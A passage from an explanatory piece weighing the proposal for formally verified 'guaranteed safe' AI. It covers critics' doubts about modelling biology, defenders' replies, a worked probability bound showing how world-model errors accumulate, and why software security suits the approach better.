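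Dickson thinks biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that would make a DNA sequence only after bounding the risk of harmful uses. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. He also doubts that anyone could confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof without taking it apart.

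Ammann answers that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as it never excludes something that could happen. The tank's model, for example, allows any demand between 200 and 400 mm. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and blocking the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify.

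Dickson seems to demand too much precision, since a bridge engineer doesn't simulate every atom of steel. But a cautious model is helpful only if it is correct and still allows useful actions, and it isn't clear that anyone can build one for human cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks the biological proposals are far beyond current science. He welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann herself considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

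A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly errors in the world model can outweigh errors in the checker. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a plan that is proved safe for $n$ steps will really be safe with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and hourly steps, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day but less than 0.02% for a year. Even a perfect checker can't improve these figures. Shorter periods help, as does a monitor that switches to the backup controller when the tank's real level falls outside the predicted bounds.

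The checker accounts for a larger share of the risk in software, where the world model can be an exact description of a programming language or a processor. ARIA's move to cybersecurity therefore brings its programme to the area where proof-assistant developers' experience is most relevant. Specifications remain difficult even there. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but saw no way to prove that the program's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The specification for such a proof would have to describe the undiscovered bug.
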